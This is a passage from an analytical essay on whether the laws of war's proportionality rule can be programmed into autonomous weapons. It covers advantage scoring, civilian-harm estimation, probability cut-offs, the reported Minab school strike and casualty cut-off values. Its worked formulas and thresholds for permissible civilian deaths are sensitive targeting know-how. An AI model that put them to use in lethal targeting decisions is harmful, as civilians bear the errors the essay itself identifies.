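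The second source is a set of human judgements. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (2022), Kwik, Zurek and van Engers proposed that annotators rate descriptions of possible results numerically by how much military advantage each would bring. A statistical regression then fits a function to these examples and predicts the number for results that nobody has rated. As with the car trained on drivers' choices, the weights are implicit in the examples.

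Annotators also need to know what the attacker is trying to achieve. The 2022 design gives the scoring step the commander's goals, the situation and the predicted result. The 2023 design gives it only the situation and the result, then applies the goals later as minimum scores. A commander who sets the minimum at 30 points would rule out C when it scores 20. But a minimum can't raise the score of an objective that a new plan has made more important.

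A learned function may also be impossible to explain. Kwik and colleagues accept this for scoring, as long as the legal tests that use the scores are explicit. The 2023 paper adds that commanders couldn't give the exact weight they attach to each additional adjutant killed or waiter injured either. That is probably true, but an explicit test on an unexplained score shows only that the software compared two numbers correctly. Zurek and colleagues concede that scoring, not comparison, is the key difficulty and perhaps the most controversial element of their approach. A machine that picks the highest of many uncertain scores will also tend to pick overestimates, so its testers have to look for them.

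A commander could instead give the machine a list of priorities. *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image* (2018) describes a similar division of labour. In a campaign for air superiority, the commander judges the relative importance of the enemy's air defences, command systems and airfields, and the machine estimates the chance of success against each with a particular kind of ammunition. The paper gives the commander this role because advantage is always relative to the aim of the operation. Such a list is quick to write and easy for a superior to check. But if it only ranks air defences first, command systems second and airfields third, the machine has no numerical value for each target to multiply by its chance of success.

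Winter sees the proportionality rule as a version of Jeremy Bentham's principle of utility, which judges an act by whether it produces more pleasure than pain. Bentham measured a pleasure by seven things: its intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time, fecundity (the chance that it leads to more pleasure), purity (the chance that it doesn't lead to pain) and extent (the number of people it affects). Winter would apply the same measures to the gains and harms of an attack, but he leaves the algorithm to officials and programmers.

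For a bridge, a planner might start by estimating that destroying it would cut supplies by 40 per cent (intensity) for 5 days (duration) to 3 enemy battalions (extent), which makes 6 battalion-days of lost supply. If the chance of destroying it is 80 per cent (certainty), the expected loss is 4.8 battalion-days. The planner would then ask how soon the front line would feel the shortage (propinquity), whether it would open the way for an advance (fecundity), and whether the attacker's own troops will soon need the bridge (purity). This is useful as a checklist, but the law doesn't treat all seven measures as Bentham did. The word "direct" may exclude the remote gains that fecundity covers, and the experts hesitated to count the losses that purity covers.

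Battalion-days also can't be converted into destroyed aircraft, let alone deaths. Winter therefore adopts a suggestion by the scholars Newton and May to measure military advantage in lives saved. On the narrowest reading, destroying a tank is worth the friendly lives and property it would otherwise have destroyed. He notes that governments already put figures on life for other purposes. In 2016, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 9.6 million dollars. Officers, lawyers and ethicists could set the values before a war, away from the danger and confusion of battle, and states could publish them or even agree on them with each other.

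A common unit would help, but lives saved is a questionable one. Most of those lives would be those of the attacker's soldiers, whose safety many of the Quebec experts refused to count in planned attacks. The experts also discussed attacks on enemy missile launchers by a party with a good missile defence system. If the defences stop nine missiles in ten, destroying a launcher saves a tenth as many lives as it would without them, so by Winter's measure it is worth a tenth as much. The experts thought that in most cases the defences would not affect whether the attack was lawful. If defences counted against an attack, a party that protected its own civilians would have less freedom to attack, and so a reason not to protect them. Even where lives saved is a fair measure, the legal test is whether the harm is excessive, not whether the attack kills more people than it saves.

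### How one target's worth depends on others

All of these methods score a target at a particular moment. The Lieber Institute's article describes an enemy tank on a hilltop beside several homes. If the tank is holding up an attack by a battalion of about 1,000 soldiers, destroying it quickly gives a large military advantage. If the battalion is instead spread out defending a town and a tank is slowly approaching, the advantage may be lower, and a strike that kills the same number of civilians might no longer be proportionate.

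Earlier strikes change the values too. While the enemy's air defences work, they may be the main obstacle to the attacker's control of the air. Once strikes have destroyed them, another target becomes the most valuable. Timing also matters, because a missile that hits an air-defence site just as friendly bombers arrive is worth more than one that hits it an hour later.

Suppose an enemy's supplies cross a river by two bridges, either of which could carry all the traffic. Destroying one bridge causes a short delay, worth 10 points, while destroying both is worth 100. No pair of fixed scores can express this, because destroying the second bridge is worth 10 points while the first stands and 90 after it has fallen. Targets can also duplicate each other. If an enemy radar gets all its power from one generator, destroying either might be worth 60 points, and destroying both would still be worth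 60.

The experts in Quebec described both patterns. Attacking all of an enemy's aircraft, airfields and radars offers a much greater advantage than attacking some of them, because control of the air makes many other operations possible. An attack on one command post achieves less if another post can take over, unless the attacker plans to destroy them all.

Ten targets can be hit in 1,024 combinations, including the one where none are hit, and twenty targets in more than a million. Nobody can score that many by hand, so the designer needs a model of how the targets support one another. The software also has to recalculate after every strike.

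It is also difficult to divide a joint gain among the strikes that produce it. Suppose that the army allows one expected death for every 20 points, and that the attack on each bridge would kill three people on average. Software that credits each strike with the full 100 points, because both belong to the same operation, would allow five deaths for each and approve both, even though the whole operation is worth only 100 points and would kill six. Software that takes the bridges one at a time can reject a plan that is acceptable as a whole, because it compares the first strike with a gain of only 10 points, rejects it, and never assesses the second. To avoid both errors, the software has to assess the two strikes as one plan, with all the gains and all the deaths. The experts made the same point about the plan to destroy every command post, where the attacker would have to consider the cumulative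 harm.

### Order and distance

A commander who ranks A above B and B above C has produced an ordinal scale, which records only the order of the options. Scores of 100, 80 and 20 fit that ranking, and so do 100, 50 and 20. But if a machine subtracts 10 points for each expected death, B's score reaches zero at eight deaths with the first set of scores and at five with the second.

| Option | Expected deaths | First scores | First scores minus harm | Second scores | Second scores minus harm |
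|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| B | 1 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 0.1 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The aircraft uses the smaller munition with the first scores and the larger one with the second, and the larger one kills three more people on average. The choice changes when B's score crosses 70. The second officer's weights for kilometres and hours moved B's score from 80 to 60, which would be enough to change the choice.

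Subtraction makes sense only on a cardinal scale, where equal gaps between scores represent equal differences in the thing measured. In degrees Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as warm as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. Weight in kilograms has both equal steps and a true zero, so 20 kilograms is twice 10.

The scale the machine needs depends on what it does with the scores. If it only compares options, a designer can add 20 points to every option in the table, including holding fire, and B still beats A by 10 points under the first set of scores. But Kwik and colleagues write the proportionality rule as a limit on harm divided by advantage, so a score of zero must mean no advantage. If annotators give a useless strike 20 points and the limit is one death for every 20 points, the machine could kill someone for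 no military gain. Annotators who score from 1 to 10 make a milder form of this error when they give a useless strike a 1.

Zurek and colleagues assume that a real number can represent each score, but leave open how to set the scale. An annotator who writes "80" may mean only "second best", and averaging such scores doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two officers both rank A first, with 100 points, and B second, but one gives B 80 and the other gives it 50. B's average is 65, and the machine chooses A. If three officers give B 80 and one gives it 50, B's average is 72.5, and the machine chooses B. All the officers rank A above B, but the machine's choice depends on how many officers of each type the army asked.

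In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a cardinal scale from choices between gambles. An interviewer could ask an officer to set civilian harm aside and choose between B's military result for certain and a gamble that yields either A's result or nothing. If the officer finds the two equally good when the chance of A's result is 80 per cent, B is worth 80 on a scale where A is 100 and holding fire is 0. If the officer finds C for certain as good as a 20 per cent chance of A, C is worth 20.

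The interviewer can also check the answers against each other. If B scores 80 and C scores 20, C for certain should be as good as a 25 per cent chance of B. An officer who asks for a 50 per cent chance has contradicted an earlier answer. But the method mixes the worth of a result with the officer's attitude to risk. A cautious officer might give up a certain B only for a 90 per cent chance of A, which would raise B's score to 90 although its effect on the enemy was the same. Even consistent answers fix the worth of each option only in relation to A, so they can't be used to work out how many civilian deaths 100 points could justify.

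## Estimating civilian harm under uncertainty

Estimating civilian harm takes guesswork, even though deaths, unlike military advantage, have a natural unit. The four-option example gives 4 expected deaths for A, 1 for B and 0.1 for C. Each figure depends on guesses about who will be near the target, what the weapon will do and what will happen in the days afterwards. Armed forces already have procedures for making such guesses, and a machine would probably use the numbers those procedures produce.

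### What existing estimates include

Military staff use collateral damage estimation to predict what an attack will do to nearby civilians and civilian buildings. CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), the public doctrine of the French armed forces, describes a version compatible with the American and NATO ones. Staff start with the nature of the target, its surroundings and the effects of the available weapons, and work through up to five levels. At each of the first four, they check whether the attack can keep the risk to civilians within a percentage chosen by the defence staff, such as 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent. If it can't, they move to the next level, which has tighter restrictions and requires a more senior officer's approval. They estimate the number of casualties only at the fifth level.

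A machine that compares options needs a casualty estimate for every attack, and this procedure doesn't produce one for attacks that pass at the first four levels. The risk in those attacks is low but not zero. If 50 people each face a 1 per cent risk of becoming a casualty, the expected number of casualties is 0.5.

The treaty covers both deaths and injuries but doesn't state how many injuries are as bad as one death. French staff estimate the probability of "injuring or killing" people as a single figure. Suppose the aircraft could carry out option B at noon or at dusk. On average, the noon attack would kill 1 person and injure 2, and the dusk attack would kill 0.5 and injure 8. If the designer counts an injury as a twentieth of a death, the totals are 1.1 for noon and 0.9 for dusk, so dusk is better. If an injury counts as a fifth of a death, the totals are 1.4 and 2.1, so noon is better.

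Analysts can't see everyone near a target, so they sometimes use standard population figures. Under *Damage Estimate Methodology* (2015), an instruction from the Chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, they apply the population density of a poor village to tents whose occupants they haven't been able to observe. Such defaults give unobserved civilians some weight, but they don't cover people who arrive unexpectedly. CICDE, the French joint doctrine centre, accepts that its own method has this limit.

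The American instruction warns analysts and commanders not to treat the results as "ground truth". It describes the estimates as "perishable" and requires staff to tell the commander about the assumptions and errors behind certain adjustments. An autonomous aircraft that circles for three hours would therefore need to update its estimate and store the uncertainty along with the number. The instruction doesn't require this kind of estimate for some weapons fired directly at a target, such as tank guns, so a ground robot might have no standard figure to start from.

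Just Security's *Avoiding collateral damage on the battlefield* warns that these procedures come mainly from counter-insurgency and many would be unworkable against an enemy of similar strength. Attacks would be more frequent in such a war, and the enemy would interfere with the attacker's information. Armies would probably also have the strongest reasons to use autonomous weapons in that kind of war.

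Even a perfect estimate of civilian harm would cover only one side of the proportionality rule. CICDE states that the estimate neither authorises nor prohibits an attack. The experts whose discussions Gisel recorded in Quebec also treated it as a statistical aid to the commander's judgement.

### Harm that comes later

The treaty counts only "direct" military advantage, but it doesn't say that civilian harm must be direct to count. Lawyers call the harm that an attack causes indirectly, often later, "reverberating effects". The Quebec experts discussed these effects in the case of the power station that supplied an enemy command post as well as homes and hospitals. They generally agreed that the attacker must consider what a power cut would do to a hospital and to the drinking water supply. Some would also count the loss of heating, especially where people might freeze to death. One expert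 thought that losing air conditioning or access to social networks was irrelevant.

Most of the experts' limits depended on what the commander could foresee. One expert described how sinking a ship in the Strait of Hormuz could raise oil prices, force a distant government to cut bread subsidies and so increase deaths from malnutrition, but considered those deaths too remote to count. The US Law of War Manual excludes remote harm because it is difficult to predict.

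Experience changes what attackers can foresee. The experts noted that the effects of power cuts in the 1990–91 Gulf War were not fully foreseeable at the time, but that attackers in later wars could no longer call them hypothetical. In 2003, the US-led coalition attacked switching stations instead of power stations because switching stations were easier to repair. A designer who gave a machine a list of indirect effects would have to revise it as armies learned more.

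CICDE asks staff to take particular care to estimate these consequences when planning an attack on a target such as a power station. Suppose such an attack would cut off a hospital's electricity for three weeks. The hospital has generator fuel for one week and ten patients who would die without power. There is a 90 per cent chance that somebody will deliver more fuel in time. The expected number of deaths is 1 if the attacker may take the likely delivery into account and 10 if not. A few of the experts would have allowed an attacker to count on help that could reasonably be expected. Most doubted or rejected this, partly because the attacker or the enemy might later decide to use its resources elsewhere.

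Often nobody will know how likely the delivery is. The experts noted that an attacker can't disregard harm just because its extent is hard to calculate. Software that adds up only the harms for which it has a figure disregards the rest, because it treats each missing figure as zero.

### Doubts about the target, success and harm

In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, the lawyers Schmitt and Schauss (2019) propose a framework for the different doubts an attacker may have. They argue that the law does not set one fixed level of certainty for all attacks, and use formulae to show how the considerations relate.

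They begin with the military side, where they multiply the value of the effect that the attacker wants by the probability of achieving it. This probability has three parts:

probability of the desired effect = chance that the target is what the attacker thinks it is × chance that the attack destroys it × degree to which destroying it produces the effect

Option B scored 80 points because the result was worth 125 points and had a 64 per cent chance of occurring. For example, the chance would be 64 per cent if the objective were certainly an enemy command post, the munition had an 80 per cent chance of destroying it, and there were an 80 per cent chance that the enemy had no backup (1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64).

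Doubt about what the target is lowers the anticipated advantage and raises the expected harm. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the building is really a home for five people. The anticipated advantage then falls to 72 points. There is also an 8 per cent chance (10 per cent × 80 per cent) that the aircraft destroys a home by mistake, which adds 0.4 expected deaths if everyone inside would die.

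Schmitt and Schauss use these quantities to ask whether an attacker may treat the building as a military target at all. Their answer is yes if:

value of the desired effect × its probability > value of the mistaken harm × its probability

They have a separate formula for proportionality, in which the harm is to bystanders. For each civilian or civilian object, the attacker multiplies the value of what might be lost by the chance of losing it, and then adds up the results. The attack is unlawful if:

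sum of (value of each civilian or object × chance of harm) is excessive relative to (value of the desired effect × its probability)

If two people in a workshop each have a 30 per cent chance of dying and eight people in the street each have a 5 per cent chance, the expected number of deaths is 1, as in option B. This number does not fall when the attack becomes less likely to succeed, because a bomb that misses the command post can still kill people in the street. Prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal argued similarly in *Gotovina* that an attacker cannot rely on a target's full value when the chance of hitting it is minimal and the chance of hitting civilian objects is certain.

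The framework tests mistaken identity and harm to bystanders separately, so software that copied it would compare the advantage with 0.4 expected deaths in one test and 1 in the other. The strike would kill 1.4 civilians on average, and a cautious designer would also compare the advantage with that total.

Under a third formula, a precaution is not feasible if the military disadvantage it would cause, weighted by probability, is excessive relative to the civilian harm at stake, weighted in the same way. Choosing B over A gives up 20 points and spares three lives, so the attacker could refuse B only if losing 20 points was excessive compared with three deaths. Schmitt and Schauss use a similar comparison to decide when an attacker may skip warning civilians.

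They caution that calculating with the formulae would "badly distort our intent", because nobody can measure the values precisely. In the test for mistaken identity, for example, suppose a programmer counts each civilian death as 20 points and values destroying the command post at 1,250 points instead of 125. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that the building is the command post, the anticipated advantage is still 80 points. The expected harm from a mistake is 3.6 deaths, or 72 points. Because 80 is more than 72, the software would approve the attack, even though the building is 90 per cent likely to be a family home.

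In case of doubt, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house or school is not in military use. States accept that some doubt may remain. The British manual, for example, applies the rule about people only where the doubt is "substantial". Schmitt and Schauss require more than speculation that a target is lawful, but above that minimum they accept more doubt for more valuable targets. The legal scholar Adil Haque would set a firmer minimum, requiring the evidence that someone is a lawful target to clearly outweigh the evidence that they are not. Haque's minimum is more suitable for a machine because a high score for the target's value can't override it. Whatever the minimum, the attacker must use all feasible means to resolve any doubt that is more than speculative.

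### One certain death or a small chance of a hundred

The sum in the proportionality formula is an average, and strikes with the same average can be very different. Each of these strikes has one expected death:

| Possible result | Expected deaths | Expected deaths if the model ignores results below 2% | Worst case | Chance of 20 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
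| 10% chance of 10 deaths | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0% |
| 1% chance of 100 deaths | 1 | 0 | 100 | 1% |

The targeting system designed by Zurek and colleagues considers only results with a reasonable chance of occurring. If the minimum chance were set at 2 per cent, the system would record the strike in the last row as harmless. It would also record option C as harmless, and therefore as safe as holding fire, if C's 0.1 expected deaths came from a 1 per cent chance of killing ten people.

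A probability cut-off can even remove harm that is certain. Suppose an attack beside a market will kill between 1 and 100 people, with each number equally likely. The average is 50.5 deaths, but each exact number has only a 1 per cent chance. A model that treats each number as a separate outcome and excludes outcomes with less than a 2 per cent chance would record no deaths.

The error also grows with repetition. If an army's aircraft carry out 200 strikes, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of killing 100 people, the software would record zero expected deaths for every strike. But the strikes would kill 200 people in total on average, and the chance that at least one of them kills 100 people is about 87 per cent.

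Designers could use the worst case instead, but almost any strike has a tiny chance of disaster, for example if the weapon goes astray and hits a full apartment block. A machine that treated such a disaster as the expected result would hardly ever fire. Its decisions would also depend on how unlikely a disaster the programmer had thought to include.

A designer could also limit the chance of mass harm, for example by forbidding any strike with more than a 0.5 per cent chance of killing 20 or more people. This would rule out only the last strike in the table. But it would allow a strike with a 0.4 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people, even though that strike's expected death toll is 4. The limit works better when it is used with the expected value than when it replaces it.

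The treaty prohibits attacks that "may be expected to cause" excessive harm, and its drafters in the 1970s did not mean "expected" in the mathematical sense. They chose "expected to cause" over "create a risk of", although the official who reported on the negotiations couldn't explain the difference. Schmitt and Schauss think the chosen phrase requires more certainty. Their reading counts against using the worst case as the estimate of harm, since the worst case may be only a remote possibility.

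Experts disagree about how to count harm that is possible but unlikely. The second edition of the *Tallinn Manual* reports that most of its experts thought an attacker either reasonably expects the harm and must count it in full, or does not and may leave it out. A minority would give less weight to less likely harm. The Harvard manual on air and missile warfare takes "expected" to mean more likely than not. A 1 per cent chance of 100 deaths therefore counts as 1 death on the minority view and as none under the Harvard test. On the majority view it counts as either 100 or none, and probably none.

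Schmitt and Schauss side with the minority. They argue that counting unlikely harm in full would restrict attackers too much, while ignoring it would disregard a real danger to civilians. Their reading is better for a machine, because an all-or-nothing test can leave out large harms. If ten people each have a 40 per cent chance of dying, no particular person's death is more likely than not, but four deaths are expected.

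Schmitt and Schauss still exclude purely speculative harm. A designer shouldn't translate this into a minimum probability, because good evidence can support a low probability. If records show that one in a hundred attacks on a certain kind of depot causes a huge secondary explosion, an estimate of 1 per cent is not speculative, though a made-up estimate of 10 per cent might be.

By expected value, all three strikes in the table are still equally harmful. The proportionality rule sets no separate limit on the chance of mass harm, but the duty to take precautions gives some support for one. According to Schmitt and Schauss, attackers must consider other weapons, tactics and targets whenever avoidable harm is more than speculative. A machine could apply this by looking for alternatives whenever the chance of mass harm exceeds a set figure, even if the expected harm is low.

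### Old data and the strike on Minab

None of these methods helps if the database describes the building incorrectly. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* explains that some civilian deaths follow a careful decision that the harm is not excessive, but others occur because the attacker misidentified the target or didn't know that civilians were there.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) says the strike killed at least 123 children and gives a range of 150 to 175 for reported total deaths. The article, from a newsletter openly opposed to the Trump administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Its headline overstates the findings. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon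 review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts.

According to American press reports cited by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), US intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images later showed that its use had changed, with brightly coloured walls and a football pitch visible by 2018. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

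US Central Command, which ran the operation, used the Maven Smart System, a battlefield intelligence platform made by Palantir. Officials said some of the command's staff relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

The official investigation has been slow. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that it began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the investigation had been with a military command for months and that leaders had delayed ordering the usual intelligence review. Lawmakers demanded the findings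 on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them in September, and CCTV reported that month that the United States had not publicly admitted responsibility for the strike.

Without the findings, outsiders can't tell how much Maven contributed or what the people who approved the strike believed about the site. It is also unclear whether Maven failed at a task it was designed for or staff expected it to do something it had never done. Under the *Galić* judgment, the test would be whether those responsible made reasonable use of the information available to them. The commercial images and the analyst's note are relevant but not enough to decide this.

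The US instruction on damage estimates includes schools among the core categories for no-strike lists and requires staff to check each target against the latest list. The check protects a school only if the database records it as a school. If the database still describes the building as military, software may count the children inside as enemy personnel or not count them at all.

A designer can make software trust old records less. Suppose 5 per cent of a country's military sites pass into civilian use each year. A record that nobody has checked for ten years would then be right only about 60 per cent of the time. If option B's objective came from such a record, its anticipated advantage would fall from 80 points to 48. If the building might have become a school with 100 pupils, and destroying it would kill them all, the expected harm from this mistake would be 32 deaths. The software can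 make this correction only if each record includes the date when somebody last checked how the building was used, which may be much earlier than the file's last edit.

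## Setting the point at which harm becomes excessive

Even when the staff agree that option A offers 100 points of advantage and 4 expected deaths, someone has to decide how many deaths a given advantage can justify. A formal model expresses that decision as a single number, the proportionality coefficient p, the largest ratio of incidental harm to military advantage that counts as lawful.

Option A will probably kill four people for an objective worth 100 points, a ratio of 0.04. For an objective of that value, a p of 0.05 allows five deaths and a p of 0.03 allows three, so a change in the second decimal place of p determines whether the aircraft may carry out A. The ratios for B (0.0125) and C (0.005) are below both limits.

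### Two quantities with no common unit

Gillard (2018) calls the essence of the proportionality rule uncontroversial. The difficulty is in comparing civilian deaths with military advantage, because they share no unit, whereas a buyer can compare a price with the value of the goods in money. The US Law of War Manual and the committee on NATO's 1999 bombing both use the phrase "unlike quantities and values", and the manual warns that the comparison does not necessarily suit quantitative analysis. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) quotes similar remarks by legal scholars, including Yoram Dinstein, who likens advantage and casualties to apples and oranges and calls comparing them "an art, not science".

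Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common scale measures both. People can still compare such values in easy cases, such as the committee's examples of the refugee camp and the ammunition dump, but the cases in between are harder. Suppose an officer can't say whether option A's four deaths are excessive for 100 points of advantage. If A were exactly on the officer's limit, one extra point would settle the matter in favour of the strike. In practice the officer would be just as unsure at 101 points. The officer is unsure over a wide range of values, but the software applies an exact cutoff. With p at 0.04, it passes A at 100 points and fails it at 99.

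Perhaps a true line exists and the officer just can't find it. That wouldn't help a designer, who can't find it either.

The committee was making an informed guess when it said that lawyers and commanders, or commanders from different armies, might disagree about when harm becomes excessive, because nobody had yet tested this experimentally.

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I suggested avoiding the comparison by setting an absolute limit on civilian losses, whatever the advantage. Vestner reports heavy criticism of this view, including the objection that it misreads the treaty, which forbids "excessive" rather than "extensive" harm. On the critics' reading, the number of deaths the treaty allows depends on the advantage, so a hundred might be lawful if the advantage is enormous and even one could be excessive if it is trivial. An army can still set a ceiling for its machines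 as a matter of policy, but it can't claim that the figure comes from the treaty.

### How far people agree

De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, asked three groups to set limits on civilian deaths: 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Everyone read about two attacks, one on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base. They also read that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage, so the duty to minimise harm should not have affected their answers. Participants who accepted the target as legitimate could allow the attack only if it endangered no civilians, allow it with almost any number of civilian deaths, name the largest acceptable number of deaths, or say that they couldn't give a reasoned answer.

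*The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), a Hebrew report on the same experiment, gives the limits that people named. The "middle half" excludes the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.

| Group | Headquarters, median | Headquarters, middle half | Air base, median | Air base, middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50–500 | 50 | 15–100 |
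| Officers | 50 | 30–200 | 50 | 20–100 |
| Public | 47.5 | 10–100 | 40 | 12–100 |

The academics and officers understood the rule in the abstract. They mostly avoided the two extreme answers, while the public split fairly evenly between giving an extreme answer and naming a number. They also tended to allow more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, which the public did not reliably do. But they disagreed on the number. A quarter of the officers who named a limit for the headquarters put it at 30 deaths or fewer, and another quarter put it at 200 or more.

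Statman and colleagues proposed a fairly generous test of agreement, in which the range covered by the middle half of a group's answers should be no wider than the median answer. They applied it to Americans and non-Americans separately, and no group of experts passed. For the headquarters target, non-American academics came closest, with a range 1.15 times the median, and American officers did worst, at 5.43 times. The kind of expertise made little difference, as lawyers answered much like philosophers, and officers with combat experience answered much like those without it.

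Nationality mattered more, as the committee had expected. American officers and academics named higher limits than their foreign counterparts and agreed less among themselves. In *Study Reveals*, an Israel Democracy Institute article on the experiment, Sulitzeanu-Kenan says of the coefficient that would convert military value into permitted deaths, "Nobody can actually say what this number should be."

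The experiment probably overstates the disagreement about p. Everyone read the same description of the headquarters, but each participant had to judge how much its loss would hurt the enemy. In a reply printed with the Hebrew report, the law professor Mordechai Kremnitzer lists this as one cause of the spread in answers, along with the vagueness of the rule and conflicting moral intuitions. If two officers both apply a p of 0.05, but one values the headquarters at 1,000 points and the other at 4,000, they will name 50 and 200 deaths respectively. A study that gave participants a fixed value for the advantage would better isolate disagreement about p.

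An earlier experiment suggests that political views are another source of disagreement. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016) asked 331 Israeli legal experts, half of them master's students in law, to judge a plan to kill two members of Islamic Jihad from the air. Each expert read one of 16 versions, which combined four aims, from punishing a past rocket attack to stopping the commanders of a deadlier one, with four settings, from a car in Gaza City to a motorcycle outside it. The answers changed with these facts, as the law requires, but they also varied with how hawkish or dovish the experts considered themselves on the Arab-Israeli conflict. This link to political views appeared whether the experts weighed only harm against advantage or went through every stage of a fuller legal test.

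Researchers can't assign political views at random, so this correlation doesn't prove that politics caused the answers. It is still a reason for caution if an army wants a panel of lawyers to choose p, because a panel with more hawks might choose a different number, even if every member knew the law and took the facts seriously.

Suppose the machine scores the headquarters at 1,000 points. The officers' median limit of 50 deaths then implies a p of 0.05, while their lower quartile implies 0.03 and their upper quartile 0.2. Option A, at 0.04, would be lawful for the median officer and unlawful for at least a quarter of them. The academics' median implies 0.125, which would allow 12 deaths for an objective worth 100 points. Qualified people would therefore disagree about any single coefficient in this range.

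*In Bello Proportionality*, a 2022 article on the experiment, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes approaching the rule through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person who decides and so gives a programmer even less to write down. The law professor Amichai Cohen, also replying in the Hebrew report, thinks the rule protects civilians mainly by obliging commanders to gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate afterwards. He notes that no court has convicted anyone for excessive harm alone, and that in the few international convictions for breaking the rule, the attacker had also failed to take precautions. If he is right, a designer has hardly any judgments from which to work out a value for p.

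### Casualty cut-off values

Armies have used numerical limits, the best known of which is the American non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Staff estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, and if the estimate exceeds the cut-off, the commander in the field can't approve the strike alone. Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) explains that such a strike needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, through a procedure called Sensitive Target Approval and Review.

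Rules of engagement are often secret, so the known values come largely from leaks, testimony and press reports. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003 the value was 30. In Afghanistan in 2008 it was reportedly 35 for strikes in urban areas, and by 2009 it had fallen to 1. The Pentagon removed the term from its doctrine in 2018.

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported much higher figures for the war in Gaza. Its unnamed Israeli military sources said the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior Hamas operative, up to 100 for a senior one, and 300 in one case. The Israeli army said that it assesses each strike individually.

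Copying an American cut-off value into a machine as the legal limit would be a mistake, because the value is not a legal standard, as Drinkall states. It depends on the theatre, the period, the mission and how much control political leaders want. Between 2008 and 2009, the reported value for Afghanistan fell from 35 to 1 without a matching change in the proportionality rule.

The cut-off is also based only on expected deaths, although the legal test weighs them against the advantage of the particular strike. Suppose an army sets the cut-off at 3. Option A, with 4 expected deaths, goes to a superior, who may lawfully approve it if the advantage is great enough. Option B, with 1 expected death, stays with the local commander. If B's advantage falls from 80 points to 2, the ratio of expected deaths to advantage rises to 0.5, but software that treats "below the cut-off" as "lawful" would still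 fire.

A machine could still use a cut-off for its original purpose, which is to refer strikes above it to a person with more authority. An aircraft that has lost contact with its base can't refer the strike, so it has to hold fire.

### Four ways to write the limit

An army that wants the machine to apply a legal limit can write it in several forms. With the invented settings below, option A gets three different answers:

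| Form of the limit | Invented setting | Option A (ratio 0.04) | Option B (ratio 0.0125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ratio | p = 0.03 | Fails | Passes |
| Table by class of target | 5 deaths for this class | Passes | Passes |
| Limit learned from past decisions | Commanders approved half of strikes at 0.045 | Passes | Passes |
| Band | A person decides between 0.02 and 0.1 | A person decides | Passes |

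Even where A passes, the duty to minimise harm may still require the aircraft to choose B.

A single ratio is the easiest form to inspect, because a lawyer can read it, object to it and ask what would change at another value. It also treats every strike alike, which is a strength, but also a weakness because any error in the advantage score carries over to the number of deaths allowed. If A's objective is scored at 100 points but is really worth 75, its true ratio is 0.053, and the software wrongly approves the strike at a p of 0.05. The coefficient also depends on the scale staff use to score advantage, so one army can't borrow another's. And under a constant ratio, the number of deaths allowed keeps rising with the value of the objective. At 0.03, an objective worth 10,000 points would justify 300 deaths, a case that few people who accept three deaths for 100 points have thought about.

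Kremnitzer suggests a test that could help an army choose p, in which decision-makers ask how many of their own civilians' deaths they would regard as justified if the enemy attacked a comparable target. If a staff would accept five foreign deaths for 100 points but only two among its own civilians, it should either lower p to 0.02 or explain the difference. The test makes it harder to set a high p just because the victims are foreign, though it doesn't produce a correct value.

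A table can set a limit for each class of target without using points. Commanders decide directly how many deaths a headquarters or a tank can justify, much as Zając proposed with his price tags. People can answer this kind of question, and De Wijze and colleagues asked their participants almost the same one. A superior can also correct one row without changing the others. The main risk lies in the boundaries between classes. If the table allows 20 deaths for a junior operative and 100 for a senior one, an analyst who reclassifies a man from junior to senior allows 80 more deaths without anybody changing a limit. Like the price tags, the table also doesn't account for whatever makes a particular target less important than most in its class.

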